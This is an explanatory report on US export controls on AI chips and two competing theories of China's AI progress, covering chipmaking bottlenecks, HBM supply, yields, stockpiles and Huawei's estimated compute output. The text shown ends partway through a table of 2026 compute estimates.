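# Compute dependence or domestic scale: two theories of China's AI progress under chip restrictions

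## What is restricted, and what do the two theories say?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make such chips. In December 2024 it added the fast memory used in those chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the companies that build the machines, have their own controls. The aim is to limit the computing power, or compute, available to Chinese companies for developing and running AI models.

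Analysts disagree about how the restrictions will affect China's AI progress. According to the dependence theory, the restrictions leave China reliant on foreign technology it cannot replace, so its AI will stay behind. According to the scale theory, Chinese chip production and the size of China's industry, energy supply and market will together make up for what other countries refuse to sell.

The dispute involves two gaps. The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, where compute may mean what each country's factories produce, what its companies own, or what its developers use, wherever the chips are. The model gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually measured in months. A country can be far behind in compute but fairly close in models, so evidence about one gap does not establish the size of the other.

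### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C is a package containing several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies do the calculations. Stacks of thin memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the AI model's numbers and feed them to the logic dies at high speed. A layer of very fine wiring connects the logic dies to the memory. A shortage of any one part leaves the others unused. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei would finish far fewer chips in 2025 than it had dies for, because it was short of memory.

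Developers need these chips in bulk for two kinds of work. The first is training, which means adjusting the billions of numbers in a model using an enormous body of text. If a training run takes 10²⁶ calculations and an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, one chip would need about 8,000 years. Fifty thousand chips would need about two months, provided they exchange results fast enough to avoid delays. According to McGuire, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

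Answering a question with a finished model, which is called inference, takes far less calculation than training the model. But the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, the chips must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory as they generate an answer, and a popular service has millions of users. McGuire notes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip, often matters more for inference than calculation speed.

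Few companies can make any of this. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips in the United States, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the logic dies. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series, Cambricon and Alibaba design rival chips, and SMIC is the main manufacturer.

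The machines that print a chip's circuits determine how fine those circuits can be. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. ASML's newer machines print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and its older ones with deep ultraviolet (DUV). China cannot buy EUV machines, so its factories print the finest layers of their chips with DUV machines in several passes. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that this severely cuts the yield, meaning the share of dies that function, and raises the cost of each chip. At the end of 2025 McGuire judged that SMIC could not get past the 7-nanometre node. The last Nvidia chip at that node, the A100, dates from 2020.

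### How the restrictions grew

Washington added the controls in stages, often to cover something the previous version had left out. The first Trump administration moved in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2020 it barred Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. It also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools. The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by reducing the data exchange speed, and it named the resulting chips the A800 and H800. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues,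 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and extended the export controls to both chips. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has ample memory bandwidth. The US government has since changed its policy on the H20 more than once.

The rules of December 2024, which covered HBM sold as a separate component, came late. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that news of the plan had leaked in July and that Chinese firms had used the time to stockpile enough memory for the next few years. Heim's list of failures also includes TSMC, which made a very large number of dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule requiring chip factories to presume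 that an advanced die is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that never enter China. Until then, a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the change was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. Operators that were already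 providing such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for American-owned customers. It repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a regulatory score calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100-equivalents (a chip's computing power expressed as a number of H100s). Leading developers train on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so on paper the rule reaches almost any rented cluster useful for training a leading model.

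Two parts of the system remained unsettled in early December 2026. Since January, Washington had reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to China case by case, but Beijing limited imports and Nvidia stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would target the DUV machines that Chinese chip production relies on. It would cover the more capable "immersion" type and the servicing of machines already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch government opposes the bill, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with it at a meeting of trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*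 (2026).

### The dependence theory

The argument needs five steps.

1. The best models take more compute every year, and cleverer methods do not remove the need, because researchers find those methods by running experiments that themselves take compute.
2. Compute on that scale requires advanced chips in very large numbers. Only an industry with EUV machines, plentiful HBM and factories like TSMC's can supply both the quality and the quantity.
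3. China cannot buy these things, and its own versions improve more slowly than the foreign ones.
4. Smuggled chips, rented compute abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) cannot fill the hole, or governments can close them off.
5. China's compute therefore falls further behind America's, and its models eventually follow.

The strong form of the compute-dependence theory is that China cannot escape its dependence. The weak form is that China will not escape it before about 2030. Anyone who expects the decisive years of AI to come sooner would need only the weak form to conclude that the dependence matters.

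McGuire mainly defends the second and third steps. He concedes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and writes that the American lead rests on chips alone. As evidence, he compares the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025, multiplied by estimates of how many chips each will make. He calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap, which is the language of the strong form. But his production forecast stops at 2027 and Huawei's published plans stop at 2028, so he makes a fairly detailed case for the weak form.

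The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and so competes with Chinese developers, holds a conditional version of the theory, in which chip shortages keep Chinese models behind only if enforcement works. Its policy essay *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. If the United States and its allies stop smuggling, offshore access and distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If they do not, Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones even though China's chip industry remains weak. The second future is a problem for the simple form of the theory, because steps 1 to 3 hold but step 4 fails, and so the conclusion does not follow.

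Both McGuire and Anthropic point out that Chinese developers complain of too little compute. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes the shortage, but its cause is less clear. Chinese cloud companies spend far less on data centres than American ones, which McGuire attributes to their being unable to get the chips to fill them. Chan lists scarce capital as a separate cause alongside the controls. If Chan is right, some of the compute gap would remain without the restrictions, and the dependence theory overstates their effect.

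### The scale theory

Here the starting point is that total compute is a product, the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each.

1. A country with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them.
2. More chips draw more electricity, and China has electricity to spare.
3. Fast connections let many chips work as one machine, which also makes up for the weaker memory of each.
4. Chinese factories can produce enough chips with the machines they have or can build, given state money and a large home market.
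5. The restrictions hasten all this, since Chinese companies that once preferred foreign chips must now buy domestic ones and help to improve them.
6. Chinese chips therefore take the place of those that China cannot buy.

The strong form is that they will substitute fully, while the weak form is only that they will do well enough for Chinese developers to stay close.

Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, according to the company. Nvidia lost most of a large market to the controls, so he had as plain an interest in the matter as Anthropic has. He warned during the Biden administration that China would respond to the controls by developing its own advanced chips, according to Fortune (2026), and he defended the position at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ray Data Co's notes on the interview, *The Idea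 That China Can’t Have AI Chips Is Nonsense* (2026), record his argument that Nvidia designs for the most work per watt because America is short of power, whereas inefficient chips are less of a problem for China because it is not. When Patel objected that Chinese chips have slower memory, Huang replied that optical links between chips get round the problem.

The second step is the least disputed, since McGuire and Anthropic, on the other side, also count energy among China's strengths. Chan gave the third some support when he told the committee that Huawei's large linked systems perform strongly, though they are less power-efficient than comparable American ones. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least support. Cheap electricity does not help a company that cannot get chips, and Chan names the capacity to manufacture advanced dies as China's main bottleneck in the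 near term.

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a fuller case for the fifth step. Chinese governments had pressed companies to buy domestic chips for decades with little success, because foreign chips were better. An estimated $150 billion of public money went into the industry under a programme that aimed for 70 percent domestic supply by the end of 2025 but reached about 30 percent. The controls gave buyers a reason to switch that subsidies had not, because buyers now feared being cut off from foreign chips. CSIS therefore expects any American advantage from the controls to be short-lived. But its analysts also say that Chinese toolmakers' recent gains are probably in older process nodes, and the restrictions have the most effect at the newest ones. Guaranteed customers are less help there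 if the toolmakers don't yet have a product to sell.

### Between the two

Heim and Chan each accept parts of both arguments. In the RAND commentary, Heim argues that controls limit a whole economy more than any one model. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products, sell them everywhere or try out as many new ones. Likewise, a country short of chips can put enough of them into one training run to get a competitive model, but it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. On this view, the gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the controls' effect. Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. A year later, Chan still put them several months or more behind.

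Chan testified that the controls have slowed China's AI by making large-scale compute hard to get, but have also set off a national effort to build a chip supply chain without American parts, and are unlikely to halt Chinese progress in the long run. He adds that Chinese policymakers mostly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care less about being first to build a machine with human-level general intelligence. For those uses, a model some months old may be perfectly adequate. Someone who thinks the first country to build such a machine gains a lasting advantage will consider the same delay much more important.

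Positions like these are possible because the two theories contradict each other only in their strong forms. The weak forms could both be true if China failed to replace foreign technology before 2030 but stayed close in models through rented chips, efficient methods and a moderate supply of its own hardware.

### Two meanings of "dependence"

People in this debate use "dependence" for two conditions that call for opposite policies. The dependence theory is about China's reliance on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the fastest chips, all of which it is denied. Washington gains power from this reliance by refusing to sell, and keeps that power until China makes its own.

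The other kind, more clearly called lock-in, is reliance on what China is allowed to have. Some US officials hoped to preserve it by selling China weaker chips, so that Chinese developers would keep writing programs for American hardware and Chinese chipmakers would lack customers. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that developers have used for years, and moving a large project to another maker's chips takes time and skilled engineers. Huang also made this argument, telling Patel that computing is unlike cars or phones because developers stay with the system they know and a company that gives up a market cannot easily return (Ray Data Co's notes, *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban*, 2026).

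A government cannot fully maintain both a chip shortage in China and Chinese developers' lock-in to Nvidia, because allowing chip sales relieves the shortage and blocking them sends customers to Huawei. Buying Nvidia chips because no Chinese chip can do the job is evidence for the dependence theory, while buying them because rewriting the software would take six months is evidence of lock-in, which may fade quickly once developers have a strong reason to switch.

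### Four tests

On four matters the theories lead to different expectations.

| Test | If the dependence theory is right | If the scale theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of compute over time | Chinese-made chips supply a flat or shrinking share of the world's compute | Their share grows year after year |
| Foreign content of Chinese chips | Production leans on foreign dies, memory and machines, and stalls when stocks run out | Foreign content falls while production rises |
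| What developers choose when they can | American chips, at home or rented abroad | Chinese chips, for training as well as inference |
| Trend of the model gap | It widens as the compute needed for training grows | It holds steady or narrows |

The first test is about shares because both theories allow for growth. Chinese output could double every year and still fall as a share of the total if American supply tripled. The choice of which compute to count also matters, because a large purchase of Nvidia chips would raise the compute that Chinese companies own without showing what Chinese factories can produce.

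Measuring foreign content requires checking where a chip's components were made. An Ascend chip with a TSMC die and stockpiled Korean memory appears in sales figures as a Chinese product, but most of what makes it hard to build is foreign. Falling foreign content supports the scale theory only if output holds up at the same time, since a factory that has run out of imported memory and makes very little will also show a low foreign share.

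Chinese developers' choice of chips would be the most telling evidence if they could choose freely. But the US government limits which chips they may buy, and the Chinese government discourages them from buying American ones, so a large order for Huawei chips may reflect an instruction. Purchases are informative when a company could have bought either American or Huawei chips, though even then it may have picked one because it was locked in, not because it thought the chip was better.

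Most people care most about the trend in the model gap, but it is the least direct of the four. Distillation, rented American chips and more efficient methods can all keep the gap small even if Chinese chipmaking does not improve. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, relative to American research. The gap also lags behind chip supply, because a model released today reflects chips that its developer obtained a year or more ago. A narrow gap therefore refutes the strong dependence theory's claim about models, but it does not show that Chinese chips closed the gap. If the gap widened after November 2026, the cause could as easily be the new rule on rented compute as any failure in Chinese factories.

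## Which parts of chipmaking does China still need from abroad?

Chinese companies can design an AI chip, print its logic dies and assemble the package. But they print the dies on older foreign machines, and they make very little of the high-bandwidth memory. In late 2026, the memory shortage limits how many AI chips China can finish, and the lack of newer machines limits how good each chip can be.

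### Logic dies

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, or mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

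where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that can't go below 0.25 for a repeating pattern of lines. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller NA of 0.33, its limit is about 10.

The finest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 20 nanometres wide. (Node names no longer match any measurement on the chip.) To print wires this fine, SMIC uses multipatterning, which builds up the pattern in several passes that each print a coarser part of it. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds etching and coating, and the passes must line up to within a few nanometres or the die fails. Finer nodes need more passes, so each costs more to produce than the last.

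The research group Epoch AI expects these costs to hold SMIC at roughly the equivalent of a 5-nanometre node until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should reach about 137 million, probably in time for Huawei's Ascend 970 in late 2028. But TSMC also plans to be using a newer process by then, and Epoch AI expects its density advantage over SMIC to stay at around two to one. McGuire's judgement that SMIC could not get past 7 nanometres therefore still more or less holds, although analysts now describe SMIC's processes as "5 to 7 nanometre class".

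### Why large dies are hard to make

Low yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because their dies are much bigger. Suppose defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D defects per square millimetre. A die with area A then has D × A defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI's example is a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies work, D is −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. An 800 mm² die from the same production line would average 2.1 defects, and only about 12 percent of such dies would work. The table applies the same defect density to Huawei's AI chips and adds a rough count of the good dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

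| Die | Area | Average defects | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 0.36 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 1.04 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 1.73 | 18% | 14 |
| Largest practical die | 800 mm² | 2.08 | 12% | 8 |

Both the 910C and the 950 use two logic dies. On these figures, a wafer yields enough working dies for 7 chips of the 910C design or 25 of the 950 design. Each 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than a 910C, but Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whose more mature process could make large dies with fewer losses, whereas Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950.

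The 70 percent figure is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's production. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than the formula predicts, and a chipmaker can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. SMIC's yields on large dies are therefore probably higher than the formula implies for any given defect density, but large dies still have lower yields than small ones.

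Advocates of the scale theory can reply that defect density falls with practice. If SMIC halved it, the yield of the 950's dies would rise from 35 to 59 percent, and that of the 910C's from 18 to 42 percent. SMIC is also adding capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at its advanced nodes by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It added that Huawei was building its own factories, which might together outproduce SMIC.

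Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. If all of them were Ascend 950s, they would need about 60,000 wafers at the yields in the table, or one month of SMIC's forecast capacity for that year. SMIC has other customers and makes phone processors on the same lines, but even at a third of these yields, the Ascend dies would take only a quarter of the year's capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's view that capacity for advanced dies is the main bottleneck. Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that memory, rather than SMIC, now limited Ascend production.

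### How HBM is made, and who can make it

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer until it is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. It then stacks eight or more dies and uses microscopic solder bumps to connect the copper in each die to the next.

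Each die added to a stack is another chance for the whole stack to fail. If each die in an eight-die stack has a 96 percent chance of being added without a fault, 72 percent of the stacks will work. At 84 percent per die, only 25 percent will, so a company that is fairly good at each step can still throw away most of what it makes.

China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which ranked fourth in DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 with 10 percent of world revenue but had almost no share of HBM revenue. SK Hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue that quarter, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters in October that it was about to begin limited production of HBM3E,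 the generation that brings in most of the industry's HBM revenue. They put its yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said the memory performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

A manufacturer would not normally launch a product if it had to discard most of the units it made. Reuters's sources said this launch went ahead because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere. Prices also suggest a shortage. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because HBM had become so expensive.

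SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates and assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much, and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. On those assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

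The first stage of this expansion may be running late. At the end of November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Unless CXMT was producing a lot of older HBM that outsiders had missed, it would have had to increase production very quickly to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of December. A delay of six months or a year would matter a lot for Huawei's output in 2027 but less for a forecast for 2030.

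Lack of money is unlikely to limit CXMT's expansion into HBM. A worldwide memory shortage has made its ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. It earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of 87 percent in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, expects the profits to help fund the expansion. This fits the scale theory, in which a large business in ordinary chips can fund the difficult one. But the same profits make HBM less attractive in the short run, because CXMT could sell every wafer it moves to HBM, where most of the output fails, as ordinary DRAM at that margin. The expansion may therefore depend on pressure from Beijing or very high prices from Huawei.

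Huawei is also designing its own memory. It plans to present an HBM design in February 2027 with twice the density of data connections in the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that the design has a 4,096-bit data interface, against 2,048 bits in the HBM4 standard, and stacks five layers of silicon. More connections can carry more data even if each one is slow, so the design might let Huawei get useful bandwidth from less advanced memory dies. But the design still has to be manufactured, and a conference paper doesn't show how many stacks Huawei can obtain or at what yield.

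### The foreign parts inside Huawei's chips

Cryptopolitan's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary* (2025) reports that the research firms TechInsights and SemiAnalysis took apart samples of the 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Many people had taken the 910C as proof that China could make its own AI chips. A teardown covers only a few samples, so it cannot show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts. To work that out, analysts have to estimate how many of these parts Huawei bought.

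Patel and colleagues put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if every one worked. They expected Huawei to use up the supply by the middle of 2026. They also counted 13 million stacks of HBM that reached China before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

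Epoch AI's estimate of what remained at the start of 2026 goes as follows.

1. Huawei received about 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which comes to 6.1 million stacks.
3. About a fifth of packages fail during assembly, so those chips really used up 7.6 million stacks.
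4. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to its estimate because Huawei probably saved part of the stockpile by using some smuggled memory in 2025. It expects Huawei to run out of stockpiled memory during 2026. If so, Heim's estimate that Chinese firms had stored enough memory for the next few years was too optimistic. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate of where the memory in Huawei's 2026 chips comes from.

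| Chip | Memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What remains of the foreign HBM stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 750,000 chips with HBM use HBM made in China. Epoch AI's estimate is close to the one Patel and colleagues made a year earlier, when they expected CXMT to make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling figure highly speculative.

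Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI puts the total at 1.5 million, and the difference is mostly the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. Its memory is slower, with only half the bandwidth of the older 910C's. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes a user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of calculation for each number it fetches from memory. Huawei reserves its HBM for the second stage, writing the answer, which depends more on bandwidth. The 950PR is a fair example of what the scale theory predicts, a domestic part that is worse but available, though it handles only part of inference.

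In early November 2026, however, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves (summarised in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E now sold for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The cheaper version of the 950DT takes four stacks, so at that price its memory would cost about $16,000, more than two-fifths of the price of the finished card.

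The report relies on anonymous traders and customers and gives no volumes, so it can't show how much foreign memory Huawei will use. Its central claim is easier to believe because CXMT's low yields and the rising card prices indicate that Huawei lacks a domestic supply.

One of the four tests was whether the foreign content of Chinese chips falls while production rises. It is falling for logic dies, because SMIC is replacing TSMC as total output grows, but so far it has not fallen for memory, except in chips that don't use HBM.

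### Packaging

Packaging is probably the step in chipmaking where China depends least on other countries. Western and Taiwanese chip companies have sent assembly work to China for decades, which has made firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian large and experienced. AI chips are harder to package than most, though, because one bad die or memory stack can ruin an expensive assembly.

The newest technique is hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, without solder, so the contacts can be much smaller and closer together. Huawei's HBM design uses it, and the company plans to stack logic dies this way in Ascend chips from 2030. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash storage, already uses hybrid bonding in mass production, but a large AI die, unlike flash memory, runs hot and doesn't tolerate defects.

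China can still buy most of the equipment, as Epoch AI's survey of the main steps found.

| Step | Main suppliers | Do export controls apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | To Lam, but not to Tokyo Electron |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO and Accretech (Japan) | To a limited extent |
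| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

A stack of two layers can be made mostly with machines that are not under export controls. Stacks of three or more need copper-filled holes through the middle layers, so the steps that use controlled machines matter more. Chinese companies appear to be buying while they can. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Some of the machines they bought may be going into storage, so the figures don't measure how much hybrid bonding Chinese factories are doing. China also has its own suppliers, including Naura, which introduced a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing, which makes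 the polishing machines that prepare the surfaces.

### The machines that print and etch

Restrictions on chipmaking machines have always had gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion DUV machine, can make 7-nanometre-class logic if the owner accepts low output and poor yields. In 2025 ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC factories. Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to write matching ones. The matching rules have often come six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories have used the time to order years' worth of machines. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT also stockpiled equipment because it expected sanctions, which were never imposed.

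Stockpiles explain how Chinese output could grow so much after 2022 without domestic lithography machines as good as the imported ones. They also make a factory's current output poor evidence of what China could do if it had to replace those machines. Domestic toolmakers are growing quickly. One of them, SiCarrier, has close ties to Huawei and has raised $2.8 billion. But the toolmakers' gains have probably come mostly in older process nodes, as CSIS found.

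EUV machines are the hardest to replace. To make the light, ASML's machines fire a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it must travel through a vacuum and be focused with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. A Chinese team that includes former ASML engineers and knows the method works could well go faster. Epoch AI still thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to arrive until after 2030.

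If that is right, it supports the weak form of the dependence theory for logic dies, since SMIC would have to rely on DUV for the rest of the decade. The scale theorist's best answer is that China may not need EUV by then if more wafers, better yields and stacking can make up for lower density. All three still require DUV machines, which the MATCH Act targets.

*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the trade publication Digitimes, reports that the US bill would let Washington act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not align their equipment controls. The bill's ban on new sales would only slow SMIC's growth, but its ban on servicing could reduce SMIC's current output, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts that Chinese suppliers may not be able to copy.

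ASML argues that the MATCH Act would backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking. The company has a lot to lose, since about a fifth of its 2026 sales come from China and up to $9 billion is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its argument is still plausible over ten years, because a factory that can't get a Dutch machine serviced has a strong reason to help a Chinese supplier improve. The argument is much weaker over two or three years, because the factory would lose output well before a Chinese replacement was ready.

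By early December 2026 the MATCH Act had not become law. Members of Congress had been trying since July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing had denounced the effort (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In late November 快科技 reported that the MATCH Act was a candidate for inclusion and that its wording was still being negotiated. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that three export-control bills needed to go into the package (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, concerns sales of finished Nvidia chips. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it was not known whether the package included the MATCH Act and, if so, whether the ban on servicing remained.

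## How much AI compute do Chinese factories produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce a little under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure falls to about half a percent if only Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are counted. Yet Chinese suppliers have taken most of their home market from Nvidia, and some banks expect them to meet nearly all of China's demand by 2028 or 2030. Both sets of figures can be right because Chinese suppliers' market share depends on how many foreign chips enter China as well as on how many chips Chinese factories make.

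### From chips to compute

A year's output of AI compute is the number of chips produced multiplied by the compute of each chip. Huawei publishes its chips' speeds but not how many it makes, so the number of chips is less certain.

Epoch AI converts a chip's speed to H100-equivalents by dividing its speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older 910C does not support this 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it in 16-bit arithmetic, where it runs at about 80 percent of the H100's speed. The table applies these speeds to estimated production for 2026.

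| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
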